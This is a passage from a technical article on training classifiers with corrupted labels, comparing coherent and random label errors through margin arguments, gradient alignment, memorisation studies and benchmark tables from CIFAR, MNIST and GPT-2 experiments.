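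The same formula gives the chance of a coherent wrong majority at other rates:

| Corruption rate | Wrong majority among 25 neighbours |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04% |
| 33.3% | 4.2% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 45% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |

Under random corruption, the equivalent figure is still only about 0.3% at a rate of 50%. The coherent errors therefore build up well before the limit. The CIFAR experiments found roughly this pattern, with a near tie at 33.3% and, for most loss functions, a large gap at 40%. Using 25 neighbours is only an illustration, since a neural network doesn't have a fixed number of them. With 101 neighbours, the figure at 40% would be about 2%, and the curve would stay flat for longer and then fall more steeply.

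The number of examples needed for the correct label to lead reliably grows as the inverse square of the margin. Among n labels, the correct one leads by n times the margin on average, while the standard deviation of that lead grows only as √n. Their ratio grows as √n times the margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many labels for the same reliability. For the average lead to be twice its standard deviation, coherent corruption requires about 100 similar images at a rate of 40%, about 400 at 45% and about 10,000 at 49%. Random corruption with ten classes requires only about four at 40%. Most of that difference comes from the wider margin. The lead also varies less by chance, because many of the labels fall on other classes and don't change it.

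Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the two-class version of this problem in 1988, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys later work. A classifier disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong. If the classifier's true error is R and a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random, the expected rate of disagreement is η + (1−2η)R. As long as η is below 1/2, a better classifier has a lower expected disagreement, but the differences between classifiers shrink by the factor 1−2η, the margin by which right labels outnumber wrong ones. At 40% corruption, a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of the labels and one with a 10% error disagrees with 42%. Telling them apart means detecting a difference of two points instead of ten, which takes about 25 times as much data.

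The corresponding theorem covers a finite set of H candidate classifiers that includes a perfect one. Choosing the candidate with the fewest disagreements gives an error below ε, with probability at least 1−δ, if the number of examples is at least

2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²).

If only an upper bound on η is known, the bound replaces η. Diochnos also shows that malicious label errors don't require more data. In that model, an adversary decides whether to mislabel each of a set of randomly selected examples. Leaving some labels correct only makes the classifier's task easier.

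The survey leaves out problems with more than two classes, but Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar result for them. For each competing label, they divide the top label's lead after corruption by its lead before. The smallest of these ratios is the image's relative signal strength. For an unambiguous image, this equals the margin, or zero if a wrong label has taken the lead. Random corruption gives every image the same signal strength, 1−ηK/(K−1).

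If the signal strength is above κ for all but a fraction ε of images, simply fitting the corrupted labels gives an error that exceeds the best achievable error by at most about ε + (1/κ)√(V/n), where n is the number of examples and V measures the classifier's flexibility. Keeping the second term constant requires n to grow as 1/κ². Zhu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method can do much better from the corrupted labels alone without further assumptions, such as that T is known.

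### Experiments near the limit

The modern experiments began with Rolnick, Veit and colleagues' *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept every correctly labelled example and added α randomly labelled ones for each. A four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST at α = 100, and a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% on CIFAR-10 at α = 10. On ImageNet at α = 5, an 18-layer ResNet placed the correct class among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

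The random labels could include the true class, so the MNIST figure corresponds to a corruption rate of 89%, just under the limit of 90%. In that training set, 10.9% of the labels for each digit were correct and each of the nine wrong digits made up 9.9%, a margin of only one percentage point. A perceptron (a network without hidden layers) scored only about 40% on the same data, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee good accuracy for every type of network.

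The design also helped the label noise average out, because Rolnick and colleagues made most of the noisy examples by repeating the same images with new random labels, which works much like redrawn corruption. To check whether repetition mattered, they used a smaller version of MNIST, with 2,500 correct labels, and found essentially the same accuracy when the noisy examples were all different images.

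Their measurements of how much data the network needed agree with the inverse-square rule. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the totals were 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase. The margin, 1/(1+α), fell from 1/11 to 1/51, so the inverse-square rule predicts an increase of about 21-fold.

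In another experiment on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues varied the direction of the errors. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and a skew δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0 the noise was uniform, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. They directed the errors mainly towards the digits that a network confuses most with the true one, towards those it confuses least, or towards digits in a random order. In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1. This is good evidence that the margin between the correct label and the most common wrong one matters more than the shape of the errors. The experiment doesn't test coherent corruption directly, because even at δ = 1 the other wrong digits received some of the labels.

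Drory and colleagues tested coherent corruption directly the following year, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their formula predicted the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method very closely. It was less exact for neural networks but got the general shape right. Under coherent corruption, the networks stayed accurate until the rate approached 50%, then began to learn the wrong labels instead of the correct ones. Under uniform noise, accuracy fell noticeably only as the rate approached 90%.

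A uniform draw over ten classes can return the true class, so a stated noise rate of 90% corrupts only 81% of labels and leaves a margin of 0.1. Coherent corruption has the same margin at 45%. The two thresholds are far apart as corruption rates, but accuracy may fall at similar margins. Priebe and colleagues later found the same two thresholds with convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a full cycle for the coherent case.

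Oyen and colleagues studied cases between coherent and random corruption. On artificial data with up to 50 classes, the corruption rate at which a small network failed depended on the number of wrong classes that shared the errors, not the total number of classes. They then tested four methods designed to handle wrong labels on CIFAR-10. CleanLab removes examples that are probably mislabelled, MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, Co-teaching trains two networks that select examples for each other, and symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) is a modified loss. The table lists their accuracies in percent, ordered by the margin that the formula above gives for an even spread.

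| Margin | Corruption rate | Wrong classes (m) | CleanLab | MixUp | Co-teaching | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 40% | 5 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 2 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| 0.28 | 60% | 5 | 81.7 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 63.5 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 1 | 83.4 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 57.4 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 2 | 73.1 | 64.3 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| 0.04 | 80% | 5 | 50.7 | 28.2 | 22.2 | 15.9 |
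| −0.20 | 60% | 1 | 21.7 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 15.5 |
| −0.20 | 80% | 2 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| −0.60 | 80% | 1 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 10.7 |

Accuracy falls as the margin falls, and when the margin is clearly negative, accuracy is often below the 10% that guessing would give. The corruption rate also affects accuracy separately from the margin. Three of the four methods did better with 40% coherent errors than with 60% errors spread over five classes, although the margin was smaller with the coherent errors. In the two rows with a margin of −0.20, accuracy was much lower at 80% corruption than at 60%. The correct label makes up 40% of the labels at 60% corruption but only 20% at 80%, so a network that doesn't always predict the most common label has a better chance of being right at 60%.

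Having more classes did not help when each class was mislabeled as only a few others. On CIFAR-100 at 60% corruption, MixUp scored 18.6% when each class was mislabeled as one other class, 34.1% when it was mislabeled as two and 48.2% when it was mislabeled as five.

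## Why random errors cancel in the gradient and coherent ones do not

Peng and Jin attribute the gap to how wrong labels affect the gradient. The gradient lists how fast the penalty changes with each of the network's weights, and training moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Each step averages the gradients of a batch, often a few dozen to a few hundred examples. They argue that correctly labelled examples push the weights in similar directions, so their gradients add up, while random errors push in many directions and largely cancel. Coherent errors all push the same way and create "a coherent, competing learning signal" that averaging can't remove.

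### The pull of each label

The argument is exact for the network's output scores at the start of training. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows that a label enters the gradient only through its difference from p, the list of predicted probabilities. Let e_j be a list with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. An example labelled j moves the scores in the direction e_j − p. An untrained network gives every class about the same probability, so p is close to u, the list with 1/K in each of its K positions. With ten classes, the label "cat" moves the cat score up by 0.9 and every other score down by 0.1.

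The pulls of all K labels add up to zero, so the wrong labels for a class y add up to −(e_y−u), the exact reverse of the clean label's pull. A random error contributes 1/(K−1) of that on average. With a fraction η of errors, the average pull on an image of class y is

(1−η)(e_y−u) − (η/(K−1))(e_y−u) = (1−ηK/(K−1))(e_y−u).

With ten classes and 50% corruption, 44% of the clean pull remains, still in the right direction. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, 2023) derives the same two terms and concludes that random errors at first only shorten the training step. It also proves that similar inputs have similar derivatives in very wide two-layer networks before training, which is why pulls from images of one class add up in the weights as well as in the scores.

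Under coherent corruption towards a wrong class w, the average pull on the scores is (1−η)(e_y−u) + η(e_w−u). At 50% corruption, the pulls towards the correct class y and the wrong class w are equal. The table shows the average pull on each score for ten classes.

| Labels | True class | Coherent target | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Random, 33.3% | +0.57 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
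| Coherent, 33.3% | +0.57 | +0.23 | −0.10 |
| Random, 50% | +0.40 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Coherent, 50% | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.10 |

At the same corruption rate, random and coherent label errors leave the gradient pushing up the true class's score equally. Coherent errors do harm by also pushing up the score of a single wrong class.

The cosine between two pulls measures how well they line up: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Two coherent errors in the same class have a cosine of 1. Two random errors carry the same wrong label with probability 1/(K−1), which gives a cosine of 1, and otherwise have a cosine of −1/(K−1). The average is

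1/(K−1) − (K−2)/(K−1)² = 1/(K−1)²,

or about 0.01 for ten classes.

### Gradients measured in a language model

Peng and Jin measured gradient alignment in GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), not in their image classifiers. They took an untrained network with 124 million weights, replaced some target tokens with random ones, and computed each example's gradient for the weights that represent the tokens. Pairs of clean gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.52. Pairs of corrupted gradients averaged 0.001, as did pairs with one of each. The table gives the average length of the summed gradients in a batch.

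| Corruption, batch size | Clean sum | Corrupted sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 4 examples | 6.13 | 0.84 | 7.3 |
| 25%, 8 examples | 11.37 | 1.36 | 8.3 |
| 50%, 4 examples | 4.19 | 1.42 | 3.0 |
| 50%, 8 examples | 7.88 | 2.06 | 3.8 |

The sums of the corrupted examples' gradients match what perpendicular gradients would produce. The length of a sum of n perpendicular gradients grows only as √n. If each gradient had a length of 1.05 and the number of corrupted examples varied by chance from batch to batch, the four averages would be 0.85, 1.37, 1.41 and 2.06.

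Cancellation accounts for only part of the ratios. The clean sums imply that a single clean gradient is already more than twice as long as a corrupted one, probably because real text repeats common words, so the gradients of its tokens reinforce each other within an example. Common words would also help align the gradients of different texts. CIFAR-10 has no equivalent, because its ten classes are equally frequent. Two correctly labelled images from different classes have a cosine of −0.11 at the output scores, so the +0.52 doesn't apply to the image experiments.

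GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so two random errors are very unlikely to pull towards the same one, and the near-zero cosine is expected. The cancellation is less complete with ten classes. Peng and Jin did not measure gradients under coherent corruption, so their evidence that coherent errors do not cancel is the fall in accuracy.

### Batch size

If random errors cancel, larger batches should make a network more robust to random labels. Rolnick and colleagues found this on MNIST, using a two-layer convolutional network and batches of 32 to 256 images. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by training on correct labels with a loss that included the expected effect of the random labels, and accuracy no longer fell as the share of random labels rose.

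They describe random labels as reducing the effective batch size, because the batch has as many images as before but a weaker learning signal. Smaller batches usually need a lower learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), so noisy labels should too. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate did fall as they added noise. Their statement that random labels shrink the gradient without changing its direction is exact only at the start of training. Once the network favours some classes, random labels also push its predicted probabilities closer together, which makes it less confident but doesn't change which class it ranks first.

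Larger batches don't make coherent errors cancel. Suppose a batch contains n correctly labelled images of one class and n wrongly labelled ones. The table compares the typical lengths of the summed wrong pulls and the summed correct pulls, for ten classes at the start of training.

| Wrong labels in the class (n) | Random | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.17 | 1 |
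| 256 | 0.13 | 1 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 1 |

The 0.11 that remains under random corruption is the small pull directly against the clean label.

Coherent errors make the gradient vary less from batch to batch, but its average points partly towards the wrong class. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026), a study of the training algorithm Muon, gives the variation that random labels add at the output as diag(d) − ddᵀ, where d is the distribution of observed labels. The total variance is one minus the sum of the squared label probabilities. For ten classes at 50% corruption, it is 0.72 when the errors are random and 0.50 when they are coherent.

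Peng and Jin also tested batch size by training GPT-2 on text with random errors. With half the tokens wrong, training failed to converge until they made the batches twelve times larger, which fits the cancellation account well. Making batches 16 times larger cut the variation in training loss by about 75%, but this is weak evidence. Averaging 16 times as many independent examples divides the variation by four whatever the labels are, and the model trained on clean text showed the same reduction.

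### Directions that many examples share

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, use gradient alignment to explain more broadly why networks generalise. A step along the average gradient changes the weights most in directions that many examples share, so it mainly teaches the network common patterns. An example that shares nothing with the others has to be fitted separately, and what the network learns from it helps little on new images.

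They measure coherence as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the individual gradients. Multiplying this ratio by the number of examples gives an estimate of how many examples, including itself, a typical example helps in one step. In a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, this estimate peaked at about 40 for a 50-layer ResNet. When they replaced the images with random pixels, it mostly stayed below 5. On ImageNet with half the labels assigned at random, the correctly labelled images had higher coherence and the network learned them sooner. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) had predicted this order and used it to explain why Rolnick and colleagues' networks could learn from so few correct labels.

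The same measure can be applied to 64 wrongly labelled images of one class, at the output scores of an untrained network with ten classes. Each image helps about 1.8 of the 64 on average if the errors are random, and all 64 if they are coherent. According to the theory, a network should therefore learn coherent errors as a general pattern and apply them to new images.

Chatterjee and Zielinski also intervened on training, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. For each weight, they replaced the average of the gradients from three small batches with the median, to suppress directions that few examples share. On a version of ImageNet with half the images replaced by noise, the network then learned the real images but not the noise, whereas a network trained the ordinary way learned both. They did not test this method on coherent errors, where it should give much less protection because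 many examples share the wrong direction.

Cancellation is also limited when the labels are fixed, because a random wrong label pushes the weights in the same direction each time its image returns, and other images oppose it only in the weights they share with it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, argue that this effect is strongest when every step uses the whole training set, and that networks can then fit wrong labels before right ones. Their main evidence comes from modular arithmetic. They also report an MNIST network that, after one pass with 5% of labels corrupted, matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and only 2.9% of the right ones. Chance explains those two figures, since a network that misclassifies 97.1% of images will match a random choice among nine wrong labels 10.8% of the time.

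### A separate cause or the same one

For images that look alike, the average pull on the class scores is d − p, where d is the distribution of observed labels and p is the predicted probabilities. From the first step, this pull raises the plurality label's score the most, and it disappears only when the predictions match the label proportions. The true class's initial gain over the most common wrong class equals the margin. Training therefore reaches the plurality label through the average gradient, which is not a second cause of the gap.

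This also makes sense of a measurement that seems to contradict the near-zero cosines in GPT-2. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini et al., 2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors and compared the average gradient of the clean images with that of the mislabelled ones. For most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels, the cosine between the two was below −0.75 in every layer. The mislabelled tenth also contributed about as much gradient as all the clean images together.

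The output-layer calculation shows that the gradients of individual random errors can be nearly perpendicular to a clean example's gradient while their average opposes it. When predictions match the label proportions, the total pulls of right and wrong labels add up to zero, so they are equal and opposite. This also holds for coherent errors, so a strongly negative cosine between the two pulls can't be used to tell which kind of corruption is present. Maini and colleagues read it as a sign that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones.

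Peng and Jin treat the collapse at 50% as strong validation of the gradient explanation, but the plurality argument predicts the same collapse. Their results at lower rates are more informative. Coherent errors in a class are perfectly aligned at every corruption rate, yet on CIFAR-10 they gave an accuracy between those of the two random-error runs at every tested rate up to 33.3%. So alignment alone isn't enough to make coherent errors more harmful than random ones. The aligned errors also have to be nearly as numerous as the correct labels, which is the comparison behind the plurality argument.

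A cleaner test would hold the margin constant and change only the alignment. With ten classes, coherent corruption at 40% and random corruption at 72% both leave a margin of 0.2. A researcher could train on each with redrawn labels, the same number of correct labels and several batch sizes. If only the plurality matters, the two accuracies should converge as the data and batches grow. If aligned errors do extra harm, the coherent runs should stay worse. If gradient noise limits accuracy, the random runs should be worse in small batches, because their labels vary more (a total variance of 0.86 against 0.48).

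Nobody in this literature appears to have run that experiment. In the nearest comparison, from Oyen and colleagues, most methods performed better with 40% coherent errors than with 60% spread errors, even though the coherent errors left a smaller margin. This is only weak evidence against alignment causing additional harm, because the coherent runs also had more correct labels and the methods were designed to resist label noise.

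## What changes when the network memorises its training labels

The plurality limit applies to a network that gives similar images the same prediction. If the wrong labels stay the same throughout training, a large network can instead memorise each image's label, and most of the difference between random and coherent corruption then disappears.

The two extremes are an ideal averager and an ideal memoriser. The averager predicts the most common label. With unambiguous images and unlimited data, it therefore gets every image right when the corruption rate η is below the plurality limit (1/2 for coherent corruption, (K−1)/K for random) and every image wrong above it. The memoriser reproduces the observed labels in proportion, so it labels an image of class i as class j with probability T_ij. Its accuracy is 1−η however the wrong labels are distributed. The table gives both accuracies in percent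 for ten classes.

| Corruption rate | Averager, random | Averager, coherent | Memoriser, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 | 20 |

At 50% coherent corruption, a network that memorises its labels and one that averages them, breaking ties at random, would have the same accuracy, so Peng and Jin's 41% is consistent with either. Their network reached 85% under random corruption, far above the 50% expected from memorising, so it was mostly averaging. Above 50% coherent corruption, memorising gives higher accuracy, because averaging gets every example wrong.

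The nearest-neighbour method can act as either learner. With one neighbour it copies a single training label, and with many it averages. These are its accuracies at 40% corruption with ten classes, if the neighbours all belong to the right class and ties break at random:

| Neighbours | Random | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 73% | 65% |
| 5 | 88% | 68% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 85% |

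At 40% corruption, the gap between coherent and random noise is zero with one neighbour, about 20 points with five, and would shrink back to zero with an unlimited number. Since there is no gap at either extreme, the large gaps that some experiments found at this rate probably come from networks that average imperfectly.

### Test errors that follow the training labels

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that a network that memorises wrong labels makes the same errors on new images in about the same proportions. In principle, it could instead memorise the wrong labels as isolated exceptions and still classify new images correctly. They relabelled a share p of the CIFAR-10 training images in class 0 (airplane) as class 1 (automobile), then trained a WideResNet, a residual network with unusually wide layers, until it matched every training label.

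They varied p from 0 to 1. An ideal averager would classify no test airplanes as automobiles until p reached 0.5, and all of them after that. The share actually classified as automobiles rose roughly in line with p, with no jump at 0.5.

Another experiment corrupted the labels in all ten classes. Each training image kept its correct label with probability 50% and otherwise received one of two wrong labels, with probabilities 30% and 20%. The two wrong labels were picked at random for each class. The correct label led by 20 points in every class, so a classifier that predicted each class's most common label would have made no mistakes. Instead, the WideResNet's test predictions for each class split among the same three labels, in close to the same proportions as in the training data.

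The errors can also stay within a group that the labels don't identify. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled the CIFAR-10 images as "animal" or "object", then gave 30% of the cats the label "object", so only 3% of all training labels were wrong. The trained network classified roughly 30% of test cats as objects and classified the other animals much as before.

The feature calibration conjecture is a proposed general rule for classifiers that fit their training labels exactly. It applies to any division of the images into groups that the same kind of classifier could learn, from the same amount of data, with an error of at most ε. Within those groups, the classifier's test predictions should have nearly the same distribution as the observed labels, with a total difference of at most ε. The conjecture has been proved for the one-nearest-neighbour method under mild assumptions. For neural networks,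 decision trees and kernel methods (which classify by measured similarity to training examples), the evidence is experimental.

A fully connected network doesn't reproduce the cat result, because it can't reliably tell cats from dogs even with correct labels. A ResNet doesn't reproduce it if training stops early, because it doesn't yet label 30% of the training cats as objects. The memoriser's 1−η therefore applies to networks that can tell the classes apart and have fitted the training labels.

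More data doesn't remove this kind of error. When a classifier averages labels, its chance errors shrink as the training set grows. But Nakkiran and Bansal don't expect a network that keeps fitting every label to approach the best possible classifier, even as data and network size grow together.

### Scoring on clean or corrupted test labels

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, had earlier stated the same rule for whole classes: a network with enough capacity predicts class j for an image of class i with probability T_ij. From this they derived two accuracy formulas:

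random: (1−η)² + η²/(K−1)

coherent: (1−η)² + η²

Both formulas score the network against corrupted test labels. A prediction counts as correct if it and the label are both right, or if both give the same wrong class. Within a class, coherent errors always match, while random errors match with probability 1/(K−1). At 50% corruption with ten classes, the formulas therefore give 27.8% for random corruption and 50% for coherent. Against clean test labels, the same rule gives an accuracy of 1−η for both, so the higher coherent figure does not mean that coherent corruption is milder. *TrustNet* (2020) extends the formulas to other patterns of label error.

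To check the rule, Chen and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer ResNet on half of it and tested it on the other half. The results closely matched the formulas' predictions, though a few were slightly lower. At 70% random corruption, the shares of test images that the network assigned to each class were close to T.

However, the network had not learned all its training labels. Its training accuracy was 58% at 70% random corruption and 40% at 80%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors the images each time they appear, making individual labels harder to fit. Test errors can evidently follow the label proportions well before the network fits every label.

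### Early learning, then memorisation

A network usually behaves as if it is averaging its training labels before it starts to memorise them. Liu and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label corruption. Early in training, it predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to their wrong labels.

During training, each label pushes up the score of its own class and pushes down the others. At first the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, so the network learns features that the images of a class share. Once its predictions match the label proportions, these effects balance, and features common to the whole class can't lower the loss any further. The network then uses features that distinguish individual images to fit their labels one by one.

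Liu and colleagues prove that this happens even in a linear classifier with two classes. Their data form two clusters in a space with slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples. Each label has probability Δ of being replaced by the result of a coin toss, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. If the clusters are compact enough, gradient descent at first moves towards the correct boundary, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled examples. Meanwhile, the pull of the correct labels weakens and that of the wrong labels strengthens, and the classifier eventually memorises every label. Random and coherent corruption are identical with two classes, so the theorem also covers early learning under coherent corruption at any rate below 50%.

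Coherent errors should be easier to memorise when there are more classes. At 40% random corruption with ten classes, an averaging network gives a mislabelled image's wrong label a probability of 0.044 and its true class 0.6. Under coherent corruption, the wrong label has a probability of 0.4, so a much smaller adjustment for that image is enough to make it the top prediction.

Memorisation also changes the network's internal features. Fan and Li compared each mislabelled image's features with the average features of its true class and of its observed class, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50% random corruption. The share of mislabelled images closer to the observed class rose from 29.0% in the first group of layers to 99.7% in the last. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Luo, Zhu and Pfister, 2019) describes a related change in the number of dimensions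 in which the features vary around an image. This number falls throughout training on clean labels, but on corrupted labels it tends to fall and then rise again if the network is poorly regularised.

### Plain training in the benchmark tables

The benchmark tables of 2018 to 2020 show how networks trained with plain cross-entropy perform when the wrong labels stay fixed throughout training. Han and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network for 200 epochs and averaged its test accuracy over the last ten. They drew random wrong labels only from the other classes, so the stated noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

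| Dataset | Coherent 45% | Random 50% | Random 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct labels | 55 | 50 | 80 |
| MNIST | 56.5 | 66.1 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.0 | 25.2 | 47.6 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to the share of correct labels in all three columns, and the gap between coherent and random corruption disappeared. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher with coherent corruption, though that training set also had five percentage points more correct labels. On MNIST, the network memorised almost all the coherent errors but still averaged out some of the random ones, which fits the idea that coherent errors are easier to memorise. Even with 45% coherent errors, its MNIST accuracy rose to a high level before declining.

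Li and colleagues reported results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at the best epoch and averaged over the last ten epochs. The table converts their stated noise rates to actual ones, assuming their asymmetric noise follows the usual five-class map.

| Stated rate | Real rate | Share of correct labels | Best epoch | Last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 18% | 82 | 86.8 | 82.7 |
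| Random 50% | 45% | 55 | 79.4 | 57.9 |
| Random 80% | 72% | 28 | 62.9 | 26.1 |
| Random 90% | 81% | 19 | 42.7 | 16.8 |
| Asymmetric 40% | 20% | 80 | 85.0 | 72.3 |

Under random corruption, the final accuracy is within three percentage points of the share of correct labels at every corruption rate. Accuracy at the best epoch is much higher than final accuracy when the corruption rate is high, with a gap of 37 points at a real rate of 72%. The best-epoch scores are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the epoch by its accuracy on clean test labels.

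The asymmetric run's final accuracy was nearly eight points below its share of correct training labels. If accuracy on the five untouched classes stayed at about 95%, it averaged about 50% on the other five, where exact memorising would give 60%. Ordinary confusion between cats and dogs may account for some of that shortfall.

When 45% of the labels are actually wrong, the final scores are 57.9% for Li and colleagues' random corruption and 49.5% for Han and colleagues' coherent corruption. This difference of about eight points isn't good evidence that coherent corruption lowers the final score more, because the networks and training schedules differ. Under random corruption, Han and colleagues' network also scored lower than Li and colleagues' relative to its share of correct labels.

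Memorisation also explains why plain cross-entropy, unlike most of the other losses, showed no gap in the 2025 CIFAR-100 experiments by Wang and colleagues. Their network trained on clean labels scored 71.0%. A network that recognised the classes equally well but memorised its labels would score 0.6 × 71.0%, or 42.6%, at 40% corruption. That is close to the measured 41.5% for coherent corruption and not far above the 38.0% for random.

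Current methods prevent most of this memorisation. In Fan and Li's 2026 comparison, the method NegScale scored 96.6% on CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise and 96.3% with 40% pair noise. On CIFAR-100 it scored 78.7% and 77.8%. For human labelling errors, the comparison also includes plain cross-entropy, which scored 67.7% on a version of CIFAR-10 with 40.2% of labels wrong. That is above the 59.8% share of correct labels, so the network had not simply copied the human errors.

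### Picking low-loss examples as clean

Many methods use the early-learning phase to find the wrong labels. They treat the examples with the lowest loss as clean, and drop the rest or discard only their labels. Han and colleagues' Co-teaching trains two networks and lowers the share of examples they keep from 100% to 1−η over the first ten epochs, before the networks have memorised much.

For a perfect averager that outputs the label proportions, the loss of each kind of label follows directly. These are the values for ten classes:

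| Corruption rate | Correct label | Wrong label, random | Wrong label, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 3.81 | 1.61 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| 45% | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2.89 | 0.69 |

Random errors still have a clearly higher loss than correct labels at a corruption rate of 50%, because each wrong label is rare. The extra loss of coherent errors falls to 0.2 at 45% and to zero at 50%. In practice, losses also vary between images because some are harder than others, and this variation can easily hide a difference of 0.2. Above 50%, coherent errors have a lower loss than correct labels, so the method keeps the mislabelled examples.

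Li and colleagues ran into this problem while developing DivideMix, which fits two bell curves to the losses and treats the examples in the lower one as clean. After ten epochs of ordinary training with 40% asymmetric noise, the network was so confident that most losses were near zero, and those of clean and mislabelled examples overlapped. Adding a penalty for confident predictions during those epochs spread the losses out again.

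DivideMix also refines the labels it keeps by blending them with the network's predictions. Removing this step cut its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 87.7% under the asymmetric noise, but left it unchanged at 94.6% under random noise at a stated rate of 50%. The kept set probably contained more wrong labels under the asymmetric noise.

A second approach checks each label against a network that never trained on it. Chen and colleagues split the data in half, train on one half, and keep the examples in the other half whose labels match the predictions. If the network reproduces the label proportions, it keeps a share 1−η of the correct labels under either kind of corruption. The kept set also contains the wrong labels that happen to match a wrong prediction. The share of kept labels that are correct is

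(1−η)² / ((1−η)² + η²/m),

where m is the number of wrong classes that share the errors evenly.

| Corruption rate | Kept labels that are correct, random (m = 9) | Coherent (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 94% |
| 40% | 95% | 69% |
| 45% | 93% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |

Chen and colleagues show that, for a given share of correct labels, coherent corruption is the worst case. At 50% coherent corruption, the kept set is as corrupted as the original. They did better than the formula predicts by using a smaller network and training it for only 50 epochs, so it memorised less. After four rounds at 50% random corruption, they had recovered about 90% of the correct labels, and about 10% of the kept labels were wrong.

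Selecting which examples to train on can still work close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching scored 72.6% with 45% coherent errors and 74.0% with 50% random errors, both far above plain training. MentorNet, which in this comparison used one network to select its own examples, scored 58.1% and 71.1%. Han and colleagues suggest that a single network reinforces its own selection errors, while two networks filter out different errors.

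Accuracy also depended heavily on how many examples Co-teaching discarded. On MNIST with 45% coherent errors, accuracy was 87.6% when it discarded 45% of each batch, 97.9% at about 56%, and 69.5% at about 68%. The pattern was similar with 50% random errors. All these runs used the true corruption rate, which a practitioner would have to estimate.

In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add up the network's uncertainty about an image over every epoch of training, counting it as positive when the top prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. A hard but correctly labelled image starts negative and turns positive, but a mislabelled one usually stays negative. They move some images into a made-up extra class and use the average score of those images as the threshold for flagging a label as wrong.

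This threshold suits errors that resemble isolated mistakes. The made-up class takes images from every real class, so no class loses many. When coherent corruption is near 50%, far more similar images share the same wrong label, and the network may predict that label from early in training. The paper tests random noise and a second rule, which exponentiates the entries of a confusion matrix to favour the classes a trained network confuses. If those entries are proportions between 0 and 1, the most likely wrong class is at most 2.7 times as likely as the least likely one, which is much closer to random corruption than to coherent corruption.

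A low loss can be misleading when the labelling errors are human. Fan and Li examined images from a version of CIFAR-100 with 40.2% human labelling errors. Among the images whose labels looked cleanest, the network's suggested replacement matched the observed label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time, so about a quarter of the observed labels were wrong.

### Stopping on a noisy validation set

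Stopping before the network memorises its labels would avoid much of the damage. The usual way to choose the moment is to monitor accuracy on a validation set, a part of the data kept out of training, but those labels may have the same errors. An averager below its limit scores 1−η on such a set, and a memoriser scores the amounts in Chen and colleagues' formulas. The difference simplifies to η times the margin:

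| Corruption rate | Averager's lead on noisy labels, random | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6 points | 12.0 points |
| 40% | 22.2 points | 8.0 points |
| 45% | 22.5 points | 4.5 points |
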